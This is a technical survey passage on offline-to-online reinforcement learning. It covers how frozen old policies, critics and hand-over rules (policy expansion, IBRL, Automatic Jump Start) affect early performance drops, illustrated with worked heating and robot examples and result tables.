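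A frozen policy can also limit the effect of a bad estimate more directly. Cho, Im and colleagues (2026), in *ANCHOR*, fine-tune the old policy itself but keep a frozen copy as a reference, and penalise the learner for moving away from it. For a given critic, the ideal solution gives each action a probability proportional to

π_old(a|s) · exp(Q(s,a)/β),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The exponential is the same as in policy expansion, but the old policy's own probability now multiplies it. If the old controller is a thousand times less likely to shut the boiler down than to use its normal setting, then with β = 1 an estimate of 11 against 10 gives the shutdown odds of only about 0.003 to 1 against that setting. In policy expansion the same estimates give odds of 2.7 to 1, because once the new policy has proposed a shutdown, it makes no difference how unlikely the old policy was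 to do the same.

Success rates under this method fell by an average of 0.12 from their starting level over the first 100,000 online steps on six robot tasks. They fell by an average of 0.37 under the fine-tuning method of Zhou and colleagues, which also continues from the offline-trained policy but has no such penalty. The protection is temporary because Cho and colleagues reduce β to zero during training so that the learner can improve on the old policy.

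### The generalized policy improvement theorem

There is a well-known guarantee for choosing among several policies by value. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to reuse policies from old tasks on a new task in the same environment but with different rewards. Their generalized policy improvement theorem starts from n policies π₁, …, πₙ, each with its own value estimate Q̃ᵢ. Every estimate must be within ε of the true value Qᵢ for every state and every action. The combined policy π then takes the action with the highest estimate found anywhere:

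π(s) = the action a that maximises maxᵢ Q̃ᵢ(s, a).

The result is that, for every state and action,

Q^π(s, a) ≥ maxᵢ Qᵢ(s, a) − 2ε/(1 − γ).

If the estimates are exact, ε is 0, so the combined policy is at least as good as the best of the n policies from every state. It can be better than all of them if different policies are best in different states. For example, combining an old controller that is good at night with a new one that is good by day would give a better controller than either alone.

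The critic may overestimate the value of the chosen action by ε and underestimate that of a better action by ε, so a single decision can lose 2ε in value. This loss can recur at every step, so the total penalty can reach the discounted sum 2ε(1 + γ + γ² + …) = 2ε/(1 − γ).

For ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the margin is 0.2/0.01 = 20. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the largest possible discounted return is 100, so an estimation error of 0.1 allows a loss of a fifth of that maximum. To limit the loss to 8 from a baseline return of 80, the estimates would have to be accurate to within 0.04 everywhere. In the boiler example the critic is wrong by 5, so the margin is 1,000 and gives no protection.

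### Why policy expansion does not inherit the guarantee

The theorem doesn't apply to policy expansion, even though policy expansion also chooses between policies (n = 2). The theorem needs a separate value estimate for each policy, one for what follows if the old controller runs the building from here on and one for what follows if the new controller does. Policy expansion has a single critic. Zhang and colleagues treat its output as the value of the combined policy, which changes with every update. In the implicit Q-learning version, the critic learns a deliberately optimistic summary of the actions in the data, so its output is not quite the combined policy's value. Neither version estimates the old policy's own value, which is needed to tell whether departing from that policy is a loss.

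The critic is also still learning, and its error has no bound that holds at every state and action. The theorem assumes that the proposal the critic rates higher is always chosen, but the rule samples between the two and sometimes picks the lower-rated one.

Of these gaps, sampling is the least serious, as some arithmetic that is in neither paper shows. Imagine a variant with a fixed critic that gives the old policy's true values. If the new proposal is worth d less than the old one, the rule takes it with probability 1/(1 + e^(d/α)), for an average loss of d/(1 + e^(d/α)). This never exceeds about 0.28α, because a larger gap also makes the bad choice rarer. By the performance difference lemma, the combined policy can then fall short of the old one by at most

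0.28α/(1 − γ).

At γ = 0.99, the bound is 28 points for α = 1 and 2.8 for α = 1/10, the value used for the mazes. If the fixed critic is wrong by up to ε, the bound grows by 2ε/(1 − γ), the same penalty as in the theorem.

So sampling at a low temperature would be acceptable. But recorded data cannot supply a critic that is accurate for the old policy on actions that nobody has tried. A fixed critic would also score every proposal by what happens if the old policy takes over afterwards, so it might reject the start of a plan that only the new policy can finish.

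### Experiments on fifteen tasks

Zhang and colleagues tested policy expansion in the same experiments that compared jump-start with ordinary fine-tuning. The fifteen tasks come from D4RL, a public benchmark that pairs recorded datasets with simulators. Six are mazes that give a reward only at the goal. The other nine use three simulated robots that have to run or hop, each with three datasets, which come from a random policy, a mediocre policy and the training history of a mediocre policy. Every method that used offline training had one million steps of it before the million live steps, and the results are averaged over five random seeds.

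The comparison included the unchanged offline policy, learning from scratch with and without the old logs, ordinary fine-tuning, Behavior Transfer and jump-start. It also included two published fine-tuning methods, AWAC and Off2On. AWAC favours actions with a high estimated advantage, and Off2On trains five policies and critics together and balances old data against new.

Policy expansion had the highest return overall. It beat every other method on most tasks and roughly matched some of them on the rest. Learning from scratch came last and made no progress in the mazes, though it performed reasonably well there when given the offline data. Ordinary fine-tuning improved considerably on the offline policy, and Off2On also did well. The comparison with ordinary fine-tuning is the most informative, because the two methods use the same algorithm in both phases and differ only in how they connect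 the phases.

The results are curves of average return, with no table of scores, so the advantage is hard to quantify. The best overall curve also does not rule out an early drop in return. Wang and colleagues later measured early losses directly and found that return drops under policy expansion too.

Another set of experiments used different algorithms in the two phases. The old policy again came from implicit Q-learning, but live learning used soft actor-critic, a standard online algorithm that rewards a policy for keeping its actions varied. The two policies can have different network structures, because the old one only has to propose actions. Policy expansion again did better overall than copying the offline networks, and better than learning from scratch with or without the old data.

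In the test without recorded rewards, there was no offline critic to transfer, but policy expansion still matched, and sometimes beat, the best of the other methods. Learning can therefore eventually succeed without a critic trained offline, although the early choices between the two policies must then be close to arbitrary.

### Which parts matter

Zhang and colleagues removed one component at a time and compared the aggregate learning curves. Leaving the offline data out of online training had the smallest effect. Starting with a new critic did much more harm, slowing learning and lowering the final return. This fits the method's design, since the critic both trains the new policy and determines which policy acts. Removing the offline policy also clearly reduced performance.

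The freezing test kept both policies but let the old one keep learning in the same way as the new one. Performance was clearly worse than when the old policy stayed fixed, even though the combined system was more flexible.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether policy expansion wins only because two networks have more capacity than one. They gave a single policy roughly twice as many parameters, and its performance improved little. Together with the freezing result, this suggests that the benefit comes from having an unchanged policy to fall back on. The tests don't show how the old policy helps. It could prevent bad actions in the first hours or keep supplying good ones for the new policy to imitate throughout training.

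The method also has its own settings. Zhang and colleagues tried half and double the usual value of 1/α but did not tune it for each task. They say other values may suit other tasks and suggest adjusting it automatically during learning. The soft actor-critic version also has a target for how random the new policy's actions should be, and setting it too high or too low hurt performance on some tasks.

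### Which policy acts where

Zhang and colleagues plotted the probability of choosing each policy as trained agents went through single episodes. The probabilities shifted repeatedly within an episode, and each policy was the more likely choice for some stretches. So the critic had not simply learned to favour the new policy everywhere, which would have made the old one a temporary aid, much as in jump-start.

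They also mapped a set of states onto a plane with t-SNE, which tries to place similar states close together, and coloured each state by the policy chosen there. The two colours covered different regions, so the policies apparently handled different kinds of states, as an old heating controller might handle cold nights and a new one mild days. A third group of plots showed how often each policy acted during training. The shares changed over time, but differently for each task, so there is no common schedule for phasing out the old policy.

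The two policies do divide the work, but the plots show only which policy's action the critic scored higher. To check whether the critic ranked them correctly, one would have to run the old policy from the states where the rule did not select it and compare the returns.

### When the combined policy ends up worse than the old one

Later experiments allow a rough version of that comparison because they report the combined policy's score beside the old policy's starting score. In twelve simulated environments, with ten seeds each, Su and colleagues ran soft actor-critic for a million steps to collect data, trained an offline policy on that data and then fine-tuned it for 450,000 steps. They also tried a second setup, with data from the best policy found so far and 400,000 steps of fine-tuning. On their scale, 100 is the level that soft actor-critic reaches when it runs alone for the whole budget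 of 1.5 million steps.

In the hopping task, the offline policy scored 108 and policy expansion ended at 77. With the second recipe, the score fell from 121 to 73. Policy expansion finished below its starting point with both recipes in all nine environments outside a group of simulated kitchen tasks. On the kitchen tasks, it mostly held its level or improved, for example from 146 to 157 on one task.

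The rule could have picked the old policy at every step of these runs, and the score would have stayed about where it began. The drops in score therefore come from the steps where the rule picked the new policy.

This may not be a failed replication. The fine-tuning lasted less than half as long as in the original experiments, and in the hopping task ordinary fine-tuning with implicit Q-learning also fell sharply at first and needed about a million steps to rise above its starting level. Su and colleagues also describe the rule as picking the policy with the higher estimate, without the sampling. Still, ordinary fine-tuning ended at 103 and 120 in the same hopping runs, so here overwriting the old policy did less harm than keeping it and letting an unreliable critic choose when to use it.

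Bad live data can have a similar effect. *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* (2025) includes a test of policy expansion on top of a version of implicit Q-learning designed to tolerate corrupted data. With clean live data, the score rose from 80 to 95. In one setting where the data on how the environment responds to actions was corrupted, it fell from 80 to 38. The corruption could affect the critic and the new policy, though not the frozen one. Under the same conditions, a modified method from the same paper ended at 78, close to its starting score.

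## Imitation bootstrapped reinforcement learning: a cloned policy as a standing alternative on robots

*Imitation Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Mirchandani and Sadigh, 2023) introduces IBRL, a method for robot arms that learn from at most a few dozen demonstrations and receive a reward of 1 for completing a task and 0 otherwise. At every step, IBRL uses a critic to choose between the actions proposed by the old and new policies, as policy expansion does. It also uses that choice when training the critic.

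The old policy comes from behaviour cloning, which trains a network to output the action the demonstrator took in each recorded state. Cloning needs no rewards and produces no critic, so the critic begins online learning with random weights. IBRL freezes the cloned policy and puts the demonstrations into the replay buffer, the store of past transitions that supplies the training batches. The critic therefore trains on some successes before the robot has any of its own.

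### Choosing the higher of two cautious estimates

At each step the cloned policy proposes an action, and the new policy proposes another with a little random noise added for exploration. IBRL trains two critics for tasks with camera images and five for tasks where the policy reads positions directly. Each critic has a target copy, a slow-moving average of its weights. The agent draws two of these target critics at random, scores each proposal by the lower of their two estimates, and takes the proposal with the higher score:

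a = the action in {a_old, a_new} that maximises min[Q′₁(s, a), Q′₂(s, a)].

Suppose the two critics in the heating example assign values of 11 and 5 to a boiler shutdown, and 10 and 9 to the old controller's valve setting. A system using only the first critic would choose the shutdown. Taking the minimum gives 5 for the shutdown and 9 for the valve setting, so the system chooses the old controller's action. Taking the minimum helps only when the critics' estimates differ, and critics trained on the same data may well make the same error.

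The rule can also keep the agent stuck on the worse action. Suppose the critic correctly values the cloned action at 0.5 but initially estimates the new policy's proposal at 0.2, when its true value is 0.9. The agent never tries the proposal, so if the critic were a table with independent entries, that estimate would never change. Hu and colleagues therefore offer a soft version, which chooses each proposal with probability proportional to exp(βQ). They set β to 10, which is equivalent to policy expansion's softmax at α = 1/10. In this example, the agent would then try the better action about 5% of the time.

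The soft version worked better when policies received positions directly as input. For camera images, Hu and colleagues kept the simpler rule. They suggest that image networks avoid the trap because changing one estimate also changes many others.

### The same choice inside the learning target

An ordinary critic of this kind learns toward r + γQ′(s′, π_new(s′)), which assumes that the new policy will act in the next state s′. IBRL assumes that the agent will take the better of the two proposals there:

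y = r + γ · max over a′ in {a′_old, a′_new} of min[Q′₁(s′, a′), Q′₂(s′, a′)].

Training then reduces the squared difference between y and Q(s, a). If the episode ends at that step, y is r. The soft version draws a′ from the softmax instead of taking the maximum.

A two-state example shows what this changes. In state A, a gripper hovers above a block, and lowering it leads to state B, where the fingers surround the block. In B, the cloned policy closes the gripper, which earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The untrained new policy opens it, which ends the episode with a reward of 0. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and all value estimates start at 0. In every round, each estimate moves halfway to its target, with B updated before A. The demonstrations supply both transitions.

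| Round | Closing in B | Lowering in A, ordinary target | Lowering in A, IBRL target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0 | 0.62 |
| Eventually | 1.00 | 0 | 0.90 |

With the IBRL target, the critic learns to value lowering the gripper even when only the cloned policy can finish the task. The new policy trains toward actions the critic rates highly, so it can learn to approach the block first and leave the grasp to the cloned policy. The ordinary target doesn't encourage the new policy to approach the block until it can grasp it.

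A rule used only to choose actions would still close the gripper in B, where the critic assigns a higher value to closing than to opening. But the critic's estimate for A would remain 0, even though the combined policy earns the reward from there, so the agent might not take the action that leads to B. Hu and colleagues class policy expansion among the methods that use the old policy only during exploration. In the main version of policy expansion, the critic's target comes from recorded actions, without comparing the two proposals.

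The maximum also carries errors back to earlier states. If both critics wrongly estimate the value of opening the gripper in B at 1.2, the target for A becomes 1.08, which is higher than the return any policy can achieve from A.

The IBRL target can be supported by an argument that the paper does not make. If both policies stayed fixed and the updates were exact, the critic would solve a smaller problem in which each state offers only two actions, one from each policy. Always taking the cloned action is one permitted solution, so the best solution is at least as good as the cloned policy from every state. This requires only one critic, whereas generalized policy improvement requires one for each policy. In practice, the new policy keeps changing and the critic must estimate the value of actions the robot has never tried, so the argument does not limit performance losses while the critic is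 still learning.

### Six simulated tasks

Four of the simulated tasks came from Meta-World, a benchmark of fairly short manipulation tasks, and had three scripted demonstrations each. The other two came from Robomimic, where people operated the simulated arm to record the demonstrations. The task of picking up a can and placing it had 10 demonstrations, and the task of fitting a square nut onto a peg had 50.

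Hu and colleagues compared IBRL with methods that use the demonstrations differently. RLPD draws half of every training batch from them. Regularised fine-tuning starts from a policy pretrained to imitate the demonstrator and penalises departures from it. On Meta-World they also included MoDem, which learns a model of the environment and plans with it.

On Meta-World, IBRL and regularised fine-tuning both solved all four tasks within 40,000 samples. Fine-tuning had a small early advantage because its new policy was already trained at the start. On the can task, the methods also reached similar final performance, though IBRL got there in fewer steps. On the nut task with camera images, only IBRL solved the task within half a million samples, while RLPD and regularised fine-tuning stayed below 60% success.

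Part of that lead comes from IBRL's use of actor dropout on Robomimic, not from the old policy. Actor dropout randomly switches off half the units in some layers of the new policy's network during training. In the versions that read positions directly, both comparison methods failed completely until they used dropout too. They then essentially solved the task, but still learned more slowly than IBRL.

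In ablations that kept dropout on, removing the cloned policy from either the learning target or the choice of actions lowered performance considerably. Removing it from the learning target did more harm, so a large part of its contribution comes through the critic.

Keeping the policies separate also let each use a network that suited it. A deep image network was best for cloning, but a shallower one learned better from live rewards. Methods that turn the cloned policy into the new one must use the same network for both.

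Another design, residual policy learning, keeps the cloned policy fixed and trains a new policy to add corrections to the cloned policy's actions. Hu and colleagues started these corrections near zero, so the robot initially behaved much like the cloned policy. This method did well against the other baselines but not as well as IBRL. Using such corrections within IBRL sped up learning on the nut task.

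They also tried a weaker cloned policy, trained on demonstrations from less skilled operators that took 271 steps on average instead of 149. Its success rate was less than half that of the usual cloned policy. IBRL started lower with the weaker policy than with the usual one but eventually reached a similar level. Hu writes in notes to the published code that the method is not sensitive to the cloned policy's exact performance. The weak-policy test was easier than it sounds, though, because the replay buffer still held the good demonstrations.

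### Three tasks on real arms

The real-robot tasks were to lift a foam block, open a drawer and hang a cloth on a hook. After training, Hu and colleagues ran each method 20 times from the same starting conditions.

| Task | Demonstrations | Live steps | RLPD and regularised fine-tuning | IBRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift, block at the edge of view | 10 | 8,000 | 75% and 80% | 95% |
| Drawer, stopped early | 30 | 10,000 | 0% and 15% | 100% |
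| Drawer | 30 | 16,000 | 50% and 85% | 95% |
| Hang | 30 | 30,000 | 15% and 35% | 85% |

Where a cell gives two scores, the lower one comes first, whichever method achieved it.

The cloned policy never succeeded with the block at the edge of view, where the demonstrations had no examples. IBRL had practised there and succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts. The cloth task was a harder test of whether online learning improves on a good existing policy, since the cloned policy already succeeded 65% of the time. After about two hours, IBRL had reached 85%, and the two comparison methods were still well below the cloned policy. The size of IBRL's improvement is uncertain because it rests on 17 successes against 13, each out of 20 attempts.

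### Success during training

For the real arms, Hu and colleagues also report how often the combined policy succeeded during training. Their curves show the percentage of successful episodes in each block of 1,000 steps, with exploration noise on and the policy still updating.

However, the curves are hard to compare with the cloned policy's test score. In the lifting and hanging tasks, the object stayed at the centre of its area until the first success and then moved gradually outward, so early episodes were easier and success could later dip because the task had become harder. Each block of 1,000 steps also contains few attempts. For hanging the cloth, it contains fewer than seven if every attempt runs to the 150-step limit.

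The robot had limits on the gripper's position and rotation, and crossing them ended the episode with a reward of 0. Hu and colleagues do not report how often this happened, or how far the success rate fell below the cloned policy's. A person reset the scene between episodes, so one failed attempt did not disrupt the next.

A plot of which policy acted during training suggests that the cloned policy gave limited protection at the start, when the new policy was at its worst. IBRL chose relatively few cloned actions at first because the new policy easily found actions that the randomly initialized critic overvalued. The share of cloned actions rose as the critic learned from the demonstrations and live failures, then fell in most tasks as the new policy improved. In the hanging task, it kept rising.

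A later method, described in *When Life Gives You BC, Make Q-functions* (2026), addresses the missing critic directly. It extracts value estimates from the cloned policy itself, then takes the action with the higher estimate.

### A 2025 variant that changes the comparison

The critic's estimates for the cloned policy can also be wrong later in training. Shen and Sloth (2025), in *Solving Robotics Tasks with Prior Demonstration via Exploration-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trace IBRL's failures to states outside the demonstrations, which the robot often reaches because of exploration noise. The critic has no data on the cloned policy's action in such a state and may assign it a lower value than an overvalued action from the new policy. IBRL then selects the wrong action both for controlling the robot and for computing the learning target.

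Their remedy is to evaluate the cloned policy only in states where the critic was trained on data that support the policy's actions. They average the critic's estimates for the cloned policy's actions over states from the demonstrations, and its estimates for the new policy's actions over states from the replay buffer. The cloned policy acts if its average is higher.

The two averages come from different states, so comparing them can select the wrong policy. Suppose the cloned actions average 0.8 because many demonstration states are close to the goal, and the new policy's actions average 0.3 because its states are further away. The cloned policy then acts even in a state where the new policy has the better proposal. The rule barely depends on the current state, so it loses IBRL's ability to use one policy in some states and the other elsewhere. Shen and Sloth propose comparing each state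 with nearby demonstration states in future work.

They also replaced TD3, the algorithm that trains IBRL's new policy, with soft actor-critic. Average rewards in simulation were as follows.

| Task | Original IBRL | New choice rule only | Soft actor-critic only | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a drawer, dense reward | 1,055 | 2,735 | 2,747 | 3,455 |
| Opening a drawer, sparse reward | 683 | 2,475 | 2,150 | 3,053 |
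| Loading a bucket, sparse reward | 71.7 | 76.5 | 69.9 | 81.8 |

Each change helped greatly on the drawer task, whose controller handles 23 state variables and 9 action variables. Original IBRL already did nearly as well on bucket loading, which has 4 state variables and 3 action variables. The evidence is thin, with two random seeds and five evaluation episodes for each trained policy.

Shen and Sloth then put the bucket-loading policy on a real wheel loader. The policy loaded material in all 25 trials, filling the bucket to 86% on average with wet sand and 79% with stone. It had learned in simulation and did not learn on the real machine, so these trials tested transfer. An earlier setup had made the boom and bucket vibrate, and Shen and Sloth switched to a simpler controller for safety.

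Shen and Sloth's rule may keep selecting the cloned policy as a fallback even if it behaves badly in unfamiliar states, because the policy's average over the fixed demonstration states does not reflect those failures. They therefore require live learning to start near the demonstrated states, with an old policy that can tolerate small departures from them.

### Running without the old policy and the critic

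As in policy expansion, IBRL's finished controller needs both policies, as well as the critics to compare their proposed actions at every decision. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the share of cloned actions never reached zero, so deleting the cloned policy could lower performance.

Keeping the critics after training is harder for a team of robots. *Imitation Bootstrapped Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Mattson and Brown, 2026) extends IBRL to teams whose critics need every robot's observations and actions, so keeping them would require constant communication or central control.

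During training, each robot has a cloned policy and a new one, and the critics score every combination of their proposals. Two robots give four combinations, and three give eight. One robot can therefore follow its cloned policy while another follows its new one. The same choice among combinations is used to compute the learning target.

To make the new policies usable alone, Zhang, Mattson and Brown add an imitation penalty. In simplified form, each new policy minimises

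−Q(s, π_new(s)) + w · g(s) · ‖π_new(s) − π_old(s)‖²,

where w sets the strength of the penalty. The gate g(s) lies between 0 and 1 and is the softmax preference for the old action:

g(s) = 1 / (1 + exp{[Q(s, π_new(s)) − Q(s, π_old(s))]/β}).

When the critic rates the cloned action far higher than the new policy's, g is close to 1 and the new policy moves toward that action. As the new policy becomes better than the cloned one, g shrinks toward 0. Ordinary training does not pull the new policy toward the cloned action in this way, because it follows the slope of the critic's estimates around the new policy's own action, and a much better action farther away does not affect that slope.

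They tested the method on four simulated team tasks, with five seeds each. The returns below are averages, and higher is better.

| Task | Cloned policies | New policies alone | New alone, trained without penalty | Combined, trained without penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching separate goals | −48.7 | −20.9 | −19.4 | −19.8 |
| Carrying a ball down a corridor | −137.5 | −68.9 | −111.6 | −81.6 |
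| Lifting a balanced package | 0.287 | 0.423 | 0.333 | 0.347 |
| Pushing a package | 15.7 | 21.3 | 17.3 | 19.2 |

In the corridor, removing the cloned policies and critics lowered performance by 30 points when there was no penalty. With the penalty, the new policies did as well alone as when combined with the cloned ones. The penalty also improved the combined policy on the two package tasks, but made no useful difference when robots only had to reach separate goals. Mixing cloned and new policies within a team made a difference only for pushing the package, where the return without mixing was 15.3, about the same as for the cloned policies.

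The new policies needed a median of 47,000 steps to pass the cloned policies in the goal-reaching task, 104,000 in the corridor and over two million in each package task. Zhang, Mattson and Brown tested the new policies alone and without noise, so the figures measure how long the learner depends on the cloned policy, not how well the combined policy performed in the meantime. In the corridor task, the cloned policies acted unconditionally during a warm-up period so that the first actions did not depend on untrained critics.

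A test with human demonstrations gave a similar result. One of the researchers controlled the two corridor robots in turn for 24 episodes, only 13 of which reached the goal. The new policies outperformed the policies cloned from these demonstrations in every seed, finishing at −87.7 compared with −143.4. All the team experiments were in simulation. The number of combinations doubles with each added robot, reaching 1,024 for a team of ten.

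## A 2025 test of early losses, and automatic hand-over

Most experiments on jump-start, policy expansion and imitation bootstrapping report how well an agent performs once it has learned. Wang and colleagues instead gave several fine-tuning methods a near-optimal policy and tracked their returns from the first step of live learning. None reliably held its starting level, including policy expansion, which keeps the old policy unchanged. They then built Automatic Jump Start, a version of jump-start that adjusts the hand-over using an estimate of the combined policy's value.

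### Starting from a near-optimal policy

The test used expert datasets from the D4RL benchmark and compared policy expansion with two other safeguards. The first, PROTO, penalises the learner for moving away from a recent copy of its own policy. The second trains ten critics offline with an algorithm that assigns low values to actions missing from the data, then continues with soft actor-critic. Wang and colleagues kept the settings from the original papers and averaged the results of 15 runs. Every method lost performance in at least one of the two simulated environments.

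Their version of policy expansion started the new policy as a copy of the offline policy, whereas the original started it as an untrained network. The start should therefore have been easier, and arbitrary proposals from an untrained network can't explain the drop. The starting policy was also better than in Zhang and colleagues' locomotion tests, which used no expert data, so performance could fall further.

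To test whether better policies fall further, Wang and colleagues trained policies offline on three datasets of different quality, then fine-tuned them with plain soft actor-critic. In the running task, performance dropped more when the initial policy was better. In the hopping and walking tasks, every agent fell to a near-random level before it recovered. All of these agents eventually outperformed soft actor-critic without offline training, so every run would have looked like a success if judged only by its final score.

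### How one exploratory step spreads an error

Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to the same kind of overestimate as in the boiler example. In their abstract version, the agent has already learned the best action in one state, but a single exploratory step takes it to a state that is absent from the recorded data and whose value the critic happens to overestimate.

An example with invented numbers, not taken from the paper, shows how long the error can last. Suppose the old controller's normal setting on a frosty night is worth 10, and the critic estimates this correctly. The critic estimates the value of a shutdown at 8 and the value of the building with its boiler off at 20, but the true value of the building in that state is 0. Let γ be 0.9, and let each update move an estimate halfway to its target. The first shutdown is an exploratory step, and its target is 0 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.

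| Night | Action | Return | Estimate for a shutdown afterwards | Estimate for the unheated building afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shutdown, as exploration | 0 | 13 | 10 |
| 2 | Shutdown, as the best estimate | 0 | 11 | 5 |
| 3 | Shutdown, as the best estimate | 0 | 7.75 | 2.5 |
| 4 | Normal setting | 10 | 7.75 | 2.5 |

Exploration causes one cold night, and the error then causes two more. With smaller updates and many unfamiliar states, recovery would take much longer.

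Conservative estimates for actions missing from the dataset do not remove this problem. Wang and colleagues point out that the offline algorithms make their estimates conservative only for states in the dataset, and that online learning soon reaches other states.

Policy expansion's frozen copy does not either, because the critic determines when it acts. After the first night, the critic rates the old controller's setting at 10 and a shutdown at 13. If the new policy proposes a shutdown, the rule selects it with probability 99.99% at the temperature Zhang and colleagues used for locomotion. Jump-start avoids this failure during the guide's hours because the clock determines which policy acts.

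Wang and colleagues also looked for signs of the problem in real training runs. They saved the offline critic, let soft actor-critic learn online for 10,000 steps, and sampled 1,000 states from the expert data. In each state, they used the saved critic to compare the updated policy's action with the original policy's. Soft actor-critic had shifted toward actions that the saved critic rated higher, although the offline policy had not preferred them. These higher ratings therefore existed before online learning began. Returns had usually fallen by the end of the 10,000 steps, but the comparison doesn't show that every one of these ratings was too high.

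This may help explain a result from Cho and colleagues, who penalised the critic for moving away from its offline version. The penalty slowed the critic's changes, but early performance still collapsed. If the offline critic already contains the errors, keeping the new critic close to it preserves them. Cho and colleagues also let the offline policy collect live data before any updates, which did not reliably prevent collapse. That data would not cover states that only a different policy reaches. However, their agents learned without the recorded data, so other causes may have contributed. They conclude that the critic-side remedies they tested are insufficient alone, which does not rule out the critic as a cause.

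Larger groups of critics gave mixed results too. When Wang and colleagues trained toward the lowest estimate from ten critics, performance in the running and walking tasks fell quickly and had not recovered after 700,000 steps. With two critics, performance also dropped severely early on, but the final policy was better. In the hopping task, larger groups did better. Training toward the median estimate made a group of ten learn faster but did not reduce the early drop.

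Fine-tuning went best when the critic's initial estimates were close to the policy's actual discounted return, and estimates that were much too low also harmed it. Wang and colleagues measured that return by running the offline policy in the simulator, a check that a hospital could not make before handing over control of its heating.

### Cautious learners improve slowly

Some offline algorithms, such as in-sample actor-critic (InAC), can simply continue learning from live data. InAC's target policy gives each action in the data a probability proportional to exp(Q/τ), where Q is the action's estimated value and the temperature τ controls how varied the policy's actions are. Actions outside the data get a probability of zero. Wang and colleagues compared InAC with two similar methods, implicit Q-learning and AWAC. All three largely prevented drops in performance, though implicit Q-learning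 did so less well. InAC was the best overall, but in a couple of settings soft actor-critic ended with much better performance than all three.

A further experiment suggests why a single policy has trouble improving without a temporary loss. Wang and colleagues mixed the initial policy with soft actor-critic's final policy in different proportions. When the initial policy was an expert, a 70–30 mix performed almost as poorly as a random policy, even though both policies were good on their own. Performance approached the optimum only when the final policy made up more than about 80% of the mix. Actual learning need not follow a straight path between the two policies, but the experiment shows that a gradual change in a policy does not guarantee a gradual change in its returns.

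Jump-start can also hand over gradually, by giving the new policy a growing share of each episode. The guide can then be trained with a cautious learner and the new policy with soft actor-critic, provided the new policy's share increases at the right time.

### Tuning the tolerance

Wang and colleagues first tried ordinary jump-start, with its usual test of whether the recent average return is within a set tolerance of the best previous average. They applied the test to live returns instead of running separate evaluations.

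The 2025 test measured the area under the return curve over the first 500,000 steps, so losses during learning counted. With an expert policy as the guide, a small tolerance worked better because there was little to gain from exploration and much to lose. With a mediocre guide, a larger tolerance worked better because it let the new policy take over sooner. The pattern appeared in three environments, with five runs per setting.

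Setting the tolerance to zero can leave the guide in control for too long. Suppose the combined policy's true performance stays constant and its measured averages are independent, differing only by chance. The second average sets a new record with probability 1/2, the third with probability 1/3, and the hundredth with probability 1/100. Over a hundred averages, the hand-over would move only about four times, even though performance never fell. This calculation is not in the paper, but it shows how a rule based on past records becomes stricter over time.

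An operator could find a better tolerance by comparing several fine-tuning runs, but each run must take place in the real environment. In the hospital, some patients would be treated with the wrong settings. Wang and colleagues regard this as unrealistic, since offline training is meant to avoid such trials. The problem extends beyond jump-start. *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes fine-tuning performance as highly sensitive to the choice of algorithm and its settings.

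Automatic rules can also contain a hidden choice of this kind. In *Vision-Language-Action Jump-Starting for Reinforcement Learning Robotic Agents* (2026), a large pretrained model guides a robot until the robot's reward indicates that it is learning. The threshold is a reward of 3, chosen because rewards hovered around 2 in runs where the robot was still stuck, so someone had to observe runs on the task to set it.

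Wang and colleagues also tried replacing the performance test with fixed hand-over schedules. They used three schedule shapes at four speeds each, and all of them led to severe drops in performance.

### How Automatic Jump Start works

Automatic Jump Start begins with two copies of an offline policy trained with InAC. One copy is the guide, and the other is the new policy, which soft actor-critic updates. The length of the guide's turn, h, starts at the maximum episode length T, so the guide initially acts for the whole episode.

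The algorithm judges the combined policy with fitted Q evaluation, which trains a separate estimator F(s, a). For each stored transition, it computes the target

y = r + γF(s′, a′),

where a′ is the action that the policy under evaluation would take in s′. It then reduces the squared difference between F(s, a) and y. A slowly refreshed copy of F supplies the value on the right, so the target does not shift with every update.

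Suppose the logs record that the caretakers opened the valves to 60% at ten at night and that the building was warm at ten past. The recorded reward and next state come from the caretakers' action, but a′ comes from the new controller. Fitted Q evaluation chains such transitions together, so it can estimate the value of a controller that never produced the logs. It then averages F over the recorded starting states, with actions drawn from the new controller, to get a single number.

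Wang and colleagues chose this method because an average of a few returns is unbiased but varies a lot. Fitted Q evaluation can use every stored transition, which reduces the variation but may introduce bias. If the new policy picks an action in s′ that the data do not cover, F's value for that action is unsupported. The critic in the boiler example has the same weakness.

Before live learning starts, the algorithm trains F on the logs and saves the guide's estimated value, v₀. The agent then runs an episode and updates both policies on the new data as it goes. It also keeps training F on the logs and live experience together. After the episode, it computes a new estimate, v, for the combined policy. If v ≥ v₀, it shortens the guide's turn:

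h ← max(0, h − Δ), with Δ = 2T/j,

where j is the planned number of episodes. If v is lower, h stays the same.

For a year in the hospital, T is 144 and j is 365, so each success moves the hand-over about eight minutes earlier. The new controller could run whole days only after 183 successes, about halfway through the year. The algorithm removes the tolerance, but the planned length of training limits how fast the hand-over can move.

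Comparing with v₀ avoids the problem of ever-higher records, because lucky results do not make later tests harder for a combined policy that stays at the guide's original level.

As in the original jump-start, the pseudocode has no step that increases h. If the estimate collapses after a hand-over, the algorithm just leaves h unchanged rather than giving the new policy more time.

### Results in nine settings

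Wang and colleagues tested the method on running, hopping and walking robots, each with an expert dataset, a mediocre one and a mixture of the two. They ran 15 seeds in each of the nine settings without tuning anything during fine-tuning. They averaged the worst relative drop across the settings, as well as the gain in the last 10% of training over the offline policy.

The paper plots these averages without printing the values. The table gives each method's result relative to Automatic Jump Start.

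| Method | Worst drop | Final gain |
|---|---|---|
| InAC throughout | slightly smaller | smaller |
| Soft actor-critic after InAC | much larger | similar |
| Jump-start with implicit Q-learning, zero tolerance | slightly smaller | much smaller |
| Jump-start with InAC and soft actor-critic, zero tolerance | slightly smaller | smaller, but larger than with implicit Q-learning |

Policy expansion learned faster than InAC but again did not prevent drops. Another jump-start variant used the best of three tolerances, 0%, 5% and 10%. Tuning increased its gains, but in most settings the variant did no better than Automatic Jump Start, which did not need this tuning.

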